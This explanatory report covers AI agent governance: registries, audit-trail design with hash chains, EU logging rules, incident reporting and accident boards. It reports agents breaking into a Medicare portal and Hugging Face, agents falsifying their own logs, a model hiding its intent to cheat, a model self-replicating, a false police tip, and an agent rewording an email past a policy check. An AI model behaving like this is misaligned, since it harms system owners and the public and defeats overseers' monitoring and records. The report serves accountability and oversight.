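| Estonia | A person's identifier, linked agents and their permissions | Anyone who wants an agent to act under the scheme | The state, for the person's identity | The agent has no authority under the scheme |
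| Autonomy Under Law | The agent, the responsible person and the limits on its authority | Everyone whose agent does anything consequential | An independent registrar, plus software before each act | Other participants refuse to deal with the agent |
| ERC-8004 | An identifier, feedback and results of checks | Nobody | Other users | Others may avoid the agent |

### How do you count agents?

*How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical group in which 18 copies of Claude work alongside modules of a future GPT model and some small Qwen models. The copies of Claude start out identical, but each has its own tasks and memory, so they could count as one agent or as 18. If the whole group, including the GPT modules and Qwen models, acts together, perhaps all of it should count as a single agent.

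A registry with an entry for each running copy of an agent would be out of date within minutes during a project the size of OpenAI's hacking test. An operator can also change an agent within minutes by giving it a new model, new instructions or another tool.

A registry works best if it lists operators and makes each one responsible for telling its own agents apart. A company register doesn't list every employee, but the company still has to know who works for it. Under Warner's draft, providers would register, and Estonia would attach the permanent identifier to a person. With this approach, an entry has to change only when something important changes, such as the operator, the contact or the purpose. Vahtras similarly observes that an agent's legal mandate will outlast any individual AI model.

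A certificate of good behaviour goes out of date sooner than a registration. A car keeps its number plate for years, but it needs regular inspections because its brakes wear out. An agent can change substantially in an afternoon, so its certificate should name the tested version and expire when the operator makes a major change. Otherwise an operator could get a cautious agent certified, then switch it to a more aggressive model and keep the certificate.

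### What if the dangerous agents stay off the list?

A registry, like a credential, covers only agents whose operators take part. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* considers agents with no traceable person or company behind them, for example because the owner has died.

Supporters of registration reply that the law can put the duty on whoever deals with the agent. Most agents need to rent computers, move money or make contracts. Broughel, a critic of the idea, explains that if cloud and payment companies were liable for serving unregistered agents, they would ask for a registration before doing business. Blycha and colleagues expect refusing unregistered agents to become more effective as more companies do it, because those agents will have fewer companies left to deal with.

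A registration check works only when an agent has to ask for something. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke in, so nobody could check their registration. Agents may also be able to steal computing power by copying themselves onto other people's machines, and then they would not need a cloud company to accept them as customers. Blycha and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which an openly available model spread to all eight computers on a test network in four out of five trials, although the researchers had made breaking in trivial.

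An operator who dislikes the FTC's terms could also get around the AI AGENT Act in a simpler way, by building an agent that controls the user's own browser and appears to be the user. The Act is written for agents that use a separate access point, and according to Davis Wright Tremaine, it doesn't address agents that operate this way.

Registration would still help in the same way as signed requests, by letting a site concentrate its defences on unregistered visitors. It would also leave anyone investigating an attack with fewer suspects. These benefits are modest compared with stopping rogue agents, but they would matter to an organisation like Wikimedia.

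Making access depend on registration has drawbacks too. Broughel likens it to Operation Choke Point, a US government campaign that pressed banks to stop serving certain lawful businesses. If a payment company is liable for the harmful agents it admits but faces no penalty for refusing legitimate ones, it will refuse too many, and small developers would probably be hurt first.

Warner's draft partly addresses this. A platform that refuses an agent on security or privacy grounds would have to give reasons and report the refusal to the FTC. The provider would have time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days, and could appeal. This would give the FTC a great deal of power over who may operate. The Supreme Court decided in 2026 that the president can dismiss the commissioners of independent agencies. Goodman (2026) says in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that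 the registration requirement in particular assumes a more independent FTC than now exists.

### Who checks the entries?

For many years, Britain's company register, Companies House, accepted names and addresses without verifying them. Fraudsters registered companies under invented or stolen identities, and the official listing made those companies look respectable. Compulsory identity checks for new directors began only in November 2025. A registry of agents that didn't verify its entries would invite the same abuse.

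Under the June draft of Warner's bill, an agent could spend almost six months in a registry of "trusted" agents before anyone examined it. The FTC could let providers register by attesting that they meet its terms, and the FTC or a private certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft requires registration before an agent gets access, but it does not clearly require the evaluation to be finished by then.

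A certifier is supposed to assess whether an agent serves its user faithfully, but Goodman argues that the technical means to verify this do not yet exist. Even the records of what an agent did, and why, are not reliable enough for this. An agent that misunderstands what its user wants may look much like one that favours its developer.

A registry can avoid giving false assurance by certifying only what somebody has checked, such as an operator's identity and contact details. Banks routinely verify identities. Contact details are even easier to check, since the registrar can send an unannounced message and remove operators who don't answer. Neither check shows that an agent is safe, but both would help a victim find the operator.

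Insurers have a stronger reason than most registrars to check entries carefully, because they lose money when an entry is wrong. Werbach expects registration to give insurers the information they need to cover agents. Cheaper or better cover would then persuade more operators to register without a government mandate. This depends on operators wanting insurance, and the most careless ones may not.

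A state could also reward accurate entries with limited liability. Delaware, where many American companies are registered, is considering a new legal entity for agents called the AIC, which it would test under supervision. Participants would have to put up capital, and only those who followed the rules would get limited liability, according to Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state. Consumer-protection and criminal law would still apply in full.

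Operators can already get limited liability by forming an ordinary company and running their agents through it. Limited liability offered in exchange for registration will attract them only if it is cheaper or more generous than that, and more generous protection leaves victims with less once the capital set aside for claims runs out. The exchange is better for the public if that capital is large enough to cover likely claims and operators lose the protection for making a false entry in the registry.

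An accurate registry entry may still not settle the main dispute. The lawyer who writes the newsletter The Innovation Attorney has drafted internal agreements for Delaware companies for three decades and has never seen a dispute over someone's authority depend on the certificate in the state's files. Those disputes depended on a board resolution, a clause in an internal agreement or a disorganised chain of emails. Similarly, a shop could use a registry to find out whom to call about a disputed order, but not what the customer had told the agent to buy.

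## What can an audit trail prove?

To settle a dispute over an order that an agent placed, a customer and a shop need to know what the customer asked for, what the agent sent and how the shop replied. An audit trail, the time-ordered record of an agent's work, should contain all three.

### What the record must contain

An auditor has to establish what the agent did, in what circumstances, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, argue that a verdict without any one of these is incomplete or untrustworthy. For an order of running shoes, the record would need roughly the following:

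| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Instructions | The customer's request for one pair at no more than €120, and the operator's standing instructions, which she never sees |
| Model version and settings | The exact model, and the tools it could use that day |
| Tool calls and their parameters | The order sent to the shop, with the shoe, size, price and address |
| Results | The shop's confirmation or error message |
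| Approvals and refusals | The customer's consent on her phone, or a block on an earlier attempt |
| Messages to other agents | A request to a price-comparison agent, and its answer |
| Identifiers and times | A task number that appears in every entry, the agent's identifier and the shop's order number |

Many logs leave out the parameters of an agent's actions. If an entry records that an agent queried a customer database, but not what it asked for or received, an auditor knows that the query happened but cannot reconstruct it.

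An audit trail also needs to include failed attempts, because they can change how an auditor interprets the final action. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which a policy check blocked an agent's email. The agent changed the text, a human approved the second version, and the agent sent it, disclosing information it should not have. An auditor who sees only the final email cannot tell whether the agent was doing routine work or getting around the check.

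A single missing field can make a rule impossible to check. Suppose an operator requires its agent to ask before spending more than €100. If the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from it whether the agent complied, however many entries it has. Operators therefore have to decide, before the agent starts work, which rules they will want to check.

An audit trail should also record the decisions of the people around the agent. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank needs to know which version of the chatbot was running, what its instructions were and who had approved it. In many organisations this information is scattered across configuration files, software logs and emails. Ojewale and colleagues would record each approval,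 and each waiver of a safety requirement, in the same log as the technical events, with the name of the person who gave it, the reasons and any conditions.

Nian and colleagues object that this design covers a model from training to deployment but not an agent's tool calls, retries and delegation to other agents. But the two proposals complement each other, because a recorded approval shows why the operator gave the agent access to a tool.

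Identifiers link the entries in an audit trail, and they can mislead even when every entry is accurate. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) examines systems whose software applies a different rule for what counts as "the same thing" than the one they officially declare. For example, an operator might say that an agent remains the same after someone corrects a typo in its instructions, while the operator's software assigns a new identifier after every edit. An agent with a long history of complaints would then look like dozens of agents with one complaint each, and an ordinary consistency check would not detect the problem.

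Experts broadly agree that agents should be auditable. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of AI developers and government safety institutes, contributed to an international consensus that followed a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. It makes auditability one of ten non-binding principles for managing the risks of agents. Under this principle, authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after its work. Developers should provide logging that includes plans the agent considered and rejected, and operators should protect and monitor the logs.

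### How a hash chain reveals changes

An operator that expects a lawsuit has a reason to edit its log. A hash chain allows other people to detect such edits, but doesn't prevent them.

A hash function turns data of any length into a number of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always produces the same hash. With a good function, such as SHA-256, changing one character produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data that share one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the previous hash:

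h_i = H(e_i, h_(i-1))

Here e_i is the current entry, h_(i-1) is the hash of the entry before it, and H is the hash function. The first entry uses a fixed starting value in place of a previous hash.

SHA-256 hashes are too long to calculate by hand, so this example uses a toy function that multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds the number in the new entry and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 1. The agent has a limit of €120 but pays €195, and the operator later changes the recorded payment to €95 to hide the mistake.

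| Entry | Number | Original hash | Hash recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer's price limit in euros | 120 | 157 | 157 |
| 2. Number of offers found | 14 | 823 | 823 |
| 3. Price paid in euros | 195, changed to 95 | 646 | 546 |
| 4. Shop's order number | 62 | 964 | 264 |
| 5. Delivery time in days | 3 | 671 | 771 |

The original hash of entry 3 is 646, the last three digits of 37 × 823 + 195 = 30,646. An auditor who repeats the calculation with the altered price gets 546, which doesn't match the stored hash. If the operator replaces the stored 646 with 546, the mismatch moves to entry 4, because its stored hash depends on 646. To remove every mismatch, the operator must recalculate all the hashes from entry 3 onwards, and the chain then ends in 771 instead of 671.

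An operator that controls the whole file can do this in moments. The remedy is to regularly send the latest hash to someone outside the company, such as a timestamping service. If the outsider received 671 on Monday evening, the operator cannot pass off a chain that ends in 771 as Monday's log. The outsider learns nothing about the customer or the shoes from the hash.

Publishing the hash also exposes an operator that deletes the end of the log. If the operator deleted entries 4 and 5, the first three would still form a valid chain, but the outsider's hash would match none of them. The operator can still rewrite entries made since the last publication without contradicting a published hash, so one that publishes once a day has up to a day to alter an entry.

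An operator determined to cheat could defeat the toy function. After altering the price, the operator could change the delivery time from 3 days to 903, and the chain would end in 671 again. Real hash functions are useful because nobody knows how to find such a compensating change.

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of logs on a four-level scale: no protection, storage that only allows additions, hash chains, and digital signatures. A signature shows who wrote an entry, which helps when several companies write to the same log. However, an operator that holds the signing key can rewrite its log and sign the new version. If the operator is under suspicion, even digital signatures are inadequate unless an outsider holds a copy of the latest hash.

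Checking a chain means working through its entries one by one, which is slow if a victim needs to verify only one entry among a million. A Merkle tree makes this faster. Software hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single "root" hash remains, which the operator publishes.

In a log of eight entries, someone who has entry 3 needs only three other hashes to check it: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. She hashes entry 3, combines the result with these three hashes to compute the root, and compares that root with the published one. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the check, so a million entries require about 20 (2^20 is slightly more than a million). She doesn't have to see the other entries, which is useful if they concern other customers.

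### What an intact log leaves open

If the hashes match the published ones, nobody has changed the entries since publication, but the operator may not have logged everything. Logging software often sits between an agent and its approved tools and records each call that passes through. An agent that finds another route to the internet leaves no entry in that log. Numbering the entries reveals later deletions, but not actions that were never logged.

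An intact chain doesn't prove that the entries were true either. If the operator's software writes €95 when the agent has paid €195, the chain will preserve the false figure. Agents can also falsify their own records, as some did in OpenAI's hacking tests. Operators should therefore use separate software to write the log, and should not give the agent permission to change it.

The best check on both problems is a record that somebody else keeps. The customer's bank statement will show a €195 payment whatever the operator's log contains, and it will also show a second payment that the log omits.

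Even a complete and accurate log may not explain what caused an action. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that audit trails show the order of events but not whether one caused another. Suppose an agent reads a web page and then buys gift cards for a stranger. The page may have contained hidden instructions, or the agent may have misunderstood its task.

Investigators can test such explanations by running the agent again without the page. They need many runs because the same model can respond differently each time. The UK AI Security Institute used this approach when it replayed the attack by Claude Mythos 5 and varied what it told the model about the target. A replay requires the exact instructions, the page as the agent saw it and the same version of the model, which the developer may have since withdrawn.

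### Does written reasoning show why an agent acted?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Research suggests that investigators should be careful about reading it as a confession or a statement of motive.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the correct answer was always "A". This made the models more likely to choose "A" even when it was wrong. Their written explanations gave other reasons and almost never mentioned the pattern.

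Researchers at Anthropic found a similar problem in 2025 with models trained to reason at length. They added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Their developers have since replaced both models, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

METR got a more encouraging result later that year, using hints so complicated that models had to work through them in writing to benefit from them. The models almost always revealed that they had used the hints. This suggests that written reasoning is better evidence about an elaborate plan, such as a break-in with many steps, than about a simple bias that influences a single choice.

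Training can remove evidence of intent from an agent's recorded reasoning. In an experiment that OpenAI published in 2025, researchers penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to hide the intention and continued to cheat. An investigator who relies on an agent's reasoning therefore needs to know whether the developer trained the model to make that reasoning look acceptable.

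In the Hugging Face incident, many agents wrote that the attack was out of bounds. Such a statement is good evidence that the agent had information about its limits. A log without one is much weaker evidence that the agent acted innocently, because models often leave out what influenced them.

Written reasoning can also be evidence about the operator. If an agent repeatedly writes that it is exceeding its authority and the operator ignores this for weeks, the operator will struggle to argue that later harm was unforeseeable. But the operator has to read the record first, and OpenAI was late to discover an incident in its own records involving Medicare, a public health-insurance programme. Some developers give customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, so an operator that buys access to the model may not have the original reasoning to keep.

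### The EU's logging rules

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The article specifies minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those systems must record, among other things, when each use began and ended and who verified the results. The article does not require hash chains or any other way to detect tampering.

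These rules do not apply yet. They would have started to apply to most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law entered into force on 27 July and delayed them, as the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains. The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for systems used for the purposes in Annex III, such as screening job applicants
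- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate

The delay occurred partly because the technical standards were not ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026.

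Once the rules apply, developers and operators of high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They must keep them longer if the system's purpose calls for it, although data-protection law can change the period. Developers must keep the technical documentation, which describes how the system should work, for ten years, so it may outlast the logs of what the system did by more than nine years.

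Keeping logs for only six months is short for a victim, who generally has three years to sue under the EU's new Product Liability Directive after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The directive's disclosure orders help little if the manufacturer has already lawfully deleted the logs.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces some of the Act, will be able to prevent this in some cases. The amending law (Council of the European Union, 2026) lets the office order companies to retain data and documents and to give it access to their AI systems. The office can fine companies that disobey. The power covers only the systems the office supervises directly, and an order will not restore records that a company has already deleted.

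The Act's logging rules, like the EU database, leave out most of the agents in the 2026 incidents, so the Act would not have required OpenAI to keep the transcripts that later made it possible to understand what its agents did.

### Cost and privacy

Keeping a good log adds little delay. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a checkpoint they built to intercept an agent's tool calls. It compares each call with the operator's policies, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a human, and writes a signed entry in a hash chain. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Language models typically take between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so users would not notice the difference. The researchers acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen the result, but even a delay ten times longer would be negligible.

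Reading the log takes far more work, as OpenAI's review of its 50 petabytes of records shows. Ojewale and colleagues expect busy systems to produce millions of entries, so operators will need software that summarises them and flags suspicious ones. An AI model can do some of this, but people have to check samples of its conclusions. Operators could also log an agent's routine reading briefly and record full detail only for actions that spend money, change data or contact other people.

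A detailed log is also a privacy risk. The record of a shoe order contains the customer's address, and may also contain her emails if the agent searched them for a convenient delivery date. Hackers will want such records. An employer could also monitor its staff through their agents' logs. European data-protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this can conflict with thorough logging, but don't offer a complete solution.

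Ojewale and colleagues suggest recording hashes and short summaries in the main log and keeping the full content in a separate store with stricter access. If the customer exercises her right to have her data erased, the operator can then delete the content and keep the hash, so the chain remains valid. A bare hash doesn't always protect her, though, because anyone can hash every possible phone number and see which result matches. Adding a long random number to the data before hashing prevents this, as long as the operator keeps that number secret and deletes it along with the data.

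### Who may read the record?

A log may contain the instructions that make an operator's product better than a competitor's, or details of an unfixed security flaw. Operators therefore have legitimate reasons to keep parts of it confidential, but doing so can also hide negligence.

The victim usually needs the logs most but has the weakest right to them. Under the AI Act, a national authority can demand a developer's logs if it gives reasons, but it must keep them confidential. The Act's logging rules give victims no such right. A victim may have to go to court, which is practical only if she knows whom to sue and can afford it. Insurers are in a stronger position because they can demand logs as a condition of cover.

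As a compromise, independent examiners can read the whole record, including the trade secrets, and publish only their conclusions. This works best if the operator does not choose which period they can examine. OpenAI did choose the period.

With a Merkle tree, the operator can give a victim only the entries that concern her and prove that they come from the original log. The proof covers only the entries she receives, so she has to trust the operator to include all the relevant ones. An examiner with access to the full log could check this for her. Ojewale and colleagues would also log every export of records, so people can later find out who read what.

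### When several companies hold the pieces

A single company rarely has the whole record of what an agent did online. In a purchase, the operator has the customer's instructions, the developer may have the model's full reasoning, the shop has the order and the bank has the payment record.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. A company that runs all the agents can set the rules for all of them. Companies that share a marketplace can agree on common rules, but none can impose them alone. On the open internet, no central authority governs how agents interact. The same distinction applies to logs. A company can order its own departments to use one format, and a marketplace can make a common format a condition of entry, but nobody can impose one on the open internet.

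The Singapore consensus makes whoever coordinates a group of agents responsible for keeping their logs coherent across companies. This works for a planned collaboration, but not when an agent breaks into a stranger's system, because nobody is coordinating the two companies.

The EU's AI Act will require the developer of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models or tools to agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs to comply. The 2026 amendments allow authorities to fine companies that fail to do so. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. These agreements exist to help the developer meet its own obligations, so they will not directly help an outsider.

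Companies could link their records without handing over everything. Ojewale and colleagues propose that companies publish "signed pointers", which are signed references to log entries, each with a hash and a few non-sensitive details. An auditor can then confirm that two companies are referring to the same event before asking either for the contents. Signed web requests would also help. If the agent and the shop both keep a copy of a signed order, the operator cannot easily deny having sent it, and investigators can search both logs for the signature.

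The record of which agent wrote a text often disappears when people copy the text into an email or a report. Nian and colleagues describe a method that leaves a faint statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words, so that someone with the right key can work out which agent wrote each part. In tests with groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of the text correctly. When the researchers removed all identifying information, accuracy fell to around 22–24%, which is too low to establish who should answer for a serious harm.

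Nian and colleagues describe combining partial records from several companies into a single verdict as an unsolved problem. The problem is partly technical, because clocks differ and companies use different names for the same thing. Companies also have to realise that their records concern the same event, which took OpenAI and Hugging Face a week in July 2026.

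## Who must be told about an incident, and who investigates?

Logs don't help a victim who doesn't know that anything has happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. Services Australia didn't notice the break-in and found out almost three months later, when OpenAI emailed an inbox that staff checked once a day.

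### The Medicare portal incident

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then found a way to make the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service's server run instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, personal information or credentials.

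Most of the dates below come from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November, as compiled in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). They are in Australian time. Some accounts say the agent got in on 18 June because it was still that date in California.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal. | 0 |
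| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally. | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tip-offs from the public. | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff first see the email. | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and alerts the national cyber security authorities. | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident. | 92 |
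| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details. | 95 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the incident. | 97 |

OpenAI was responsible for the first 83 of these 97 days. For up to 54 of them, it did not know what its agent had done. It found out only because the Hugging Face break-in had prompted it to review old training and evaluation runs. It then waited at least 29 days before telling anyone at Services Australia. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company says it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The flaw was still there in September, so somebody else could have used it during the wait.

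OpenAI's choice of inbox caused further delay. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October that staff had seen the matter as "a technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. A tip-off inbox is a normal place for an independent researcher to report a vulnerability, but OpenAI's agent had already gained access through the vulnerability. Kwon conceded that the company should have gone directly to government officials.

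The remaining 14 days passed after the email reached the agency in Canberra. It arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, and nobody acted on it for about 35 hours, although the agency has a 24-hour security operations centre. Staff began testing the reported flaw the following Monday. OpenAI had offered a briefing in its email, but the agency took 12 days to ask for details.

The agency needed some of this time to confirm the flaw and start fixing it before the government drew attention to it. Telling the rest of the government took longer. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led an official review, the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. It found that the government had well-tested procedures for malicious attacks, but that these were "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Officials were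 unsure whether the incident was new, so they were slow to consider what it meant for policy. The review also called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate".

### What the reporting laws require

None of the main reporting laws for AI or personal data required OpenAI to tell Services Australia. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied to developers of the most powerful models since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has one reporting rule for high-risk systems and another for the most capable general-purpose models.

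| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report | Why it did not help Services Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in an emergency | Nobody was hurt, and the law does not require notice to victims |
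| RAISE Act | Incidents much like those in SB 53 | 72 hours after the developer determines that one occurred | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | It was not yet in force |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, cut to 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | The national authority where the incident occurred | The agent was not a high-risk system in the EU |
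| AI Act, most capable models | Serious incidents of the same kinds | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The harm was probably too small, and the report would have gone to Brussels |
| EU data-protection law (GDPR) | A breach of personal data | 72 hours for the authority, and without undue delay for people at high risk | The data-protection authority and the people affected | The break-in was in Australia, with no sign of access to personal data |
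| Australia's data-breach scheme | A breach of personal information that is likely to cause serious harm | As soon as practicable, with up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach | The Information Commissioner and the people affected | There was no sign of access to personal information |

California's SB 53 sets a very high threshold for reporting an incident. Apart from deaths and injuries, it covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that secretly copies files from a stranger's server falls well below this threshold. Even when an incident qualifies, the report goes to the state and is exempt from California's public-records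 law, so the victim might never see it.

The EU's incident-reporting rule for high-risk AI systems will have little practical effect before December 2027, when the first delayed obligations for those systems begin. Its rule for general-purpose models already applies. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets the reporting deadlines for those models and gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A report within five days would have been soon enough if the EU had then passed the warning on to the Australian government, but the code doesn't require the EU to do that.

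Data-breach law requires the organisation that holds the data to notify victims, because it assumes that intruders won't report themselves. If the agent had copied patient records, Services Australia would have had to warn the patients, but the law would not have required OpenAI to do so, even though it knew about the break-in a month earlier. Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, has complained that AI companies "don't know the extent to which they are regulated already", as White reports. She has a point about companies' duties to protect their own systems and the data they hold, but there is much less law on what a company must do when its agent breaks into somebody else's system.

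Road traffic law could be a model for the missing duty. A British driver who damages another person's property must stop and give a name and address to anyone with good reason to ask. If the driver doesn't give these details, they must report the accident to the police within 24 hours. A similar rule for agents would require the operator to contact the owner of the affected system. A 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia by 15 August, 26 days before it did.

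A deadline of this kind would have done nothing about the 54 days before. If the clock starts at discovery, an operator can avoid reporting by never checking its agents' logs. Lawmakers could start the clock when the operator should have known, or require operators to monitor agents that have internet access. They would also need a threshold to exclude minor incidents, such as a crawler loading one page too many. Unauthorised access or a change to someone else's data would be a reasonable starting threshold.

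### Washington's demand and Australia's plan

The White House demanded faster reporting after Anthropic disclosed a series of incidents in October. One of the company's test models had submitted 20 US visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and the other 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and its systems were not compromised.

Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached one about an unsolved murder. In the tip, it claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page gave no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter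 personal data or buy anything, but had not forbidden it to fill in forms. The police's system flagged the tip as spam, and no detective followed it up. The police still called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

Anthropic found the incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. It took far longer to notice them than to report them. It has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is satisfied that its monitoring can catch such behaviour.

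On 9 October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force warned AI companies that immediate disclosure "is not optional", according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The task force also told Anthropic to be open with "the entities involved and the public". The statutes do not require this notice to victims, but the task force stated no penalty and cited no law, only a memorandum of understanding that the leading laboratories had signed.

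On 15 October the task force adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of its leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, will build a system through which laboratories can warn the government of breaches, hacks and similar problems. The first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. A reporting system could speed up warnings considerably, provided someone in government is responsible for passing them on to the victims. Services Australia took nine days to pass the warning it had received to the Prime Minister's office.

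Australia's government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of the review, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". This acceptance doesn't create a duty to report or set a start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out. The government is also considering an offence of "failure to prevent", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

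The Australian recommendation includes "misaligned behaviour" as well as hacking by agents, so it could apply to conduct that California's law does not cover. The false murder tip involved no hacking and did no measurable damage, yet the police would have wanted to know about it. However, if every departure from instructions counts as misaligned behaviour, a large laboratory could have thousands of cases to report, and officials might overlook the serious ones. The law could require laboratories to notify victims quickly of any unauthorised access and to send the government periodic summaries of less serious behaviour.

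### Assessors inside the laboratories

Someone also has to find out why an incident happened. Until autumn 2026, outsiders could usually investigate only if a company invited them to afterwards, as OpenAI did with the three researchers who read its agents' transcripts. Anthropic and OpenAI have since given some outside assessors ongoing access.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR now have access much like that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

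In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

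An assessor already working inside a company can notice incidents that the company has missed or has not yet disclosed. If METR had been inside OpenAI in August with access to the security team's files, it might have asked why nobody had contacted the Australian government. But an assessor whose agreement covers only a model's internal workings may have no reason, or no right, to read the security team's correspondence.

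Redactions have legitimate uses, such as hiding an unfixed flaw or a customer's name. A company could also use them to remove the facts that embarrass it most, and a reader cannot judge a blacked-out passage. Assessors could reduce this problem by publishing how much the company removed, on what grounds, and whether the redactions change their conclusions.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. Bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and their agency can order the bank to change its practices. METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it, and it cannot order Anthropic to do anything. However, METR can publish its findings, whereas bank regulators keep most of theirs confidential. The possibility of publication puts pressure on a company that cares about its reputation. Both bank examiners and METR's staff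 may gradually come to see things as the company's staff do after working alongside them for months.

### Should there be an accident board?

An accident board is a public body that investigates serious accidents to prevent the next one. The usual model is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes. An airline must notify it immediately of an accident and preserve the wreckage and flight recorders. The board can subpoena documents and testimony. It publishes a probable cause and makes recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone or write rules. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a similar National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016.

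The best argument for such a board is that it could gather evidence from everyone involved. In the Medicare incident, OpenAI had the evidence from the agent and Services Australia had the evidence from the server, but an assessor inside OpenAI has no power to demand the agency's logs. Unlike the researchers who studied the Hugging Face break-in, a board could also choose which period to examine. It would not need an invitation from a company to investigate.

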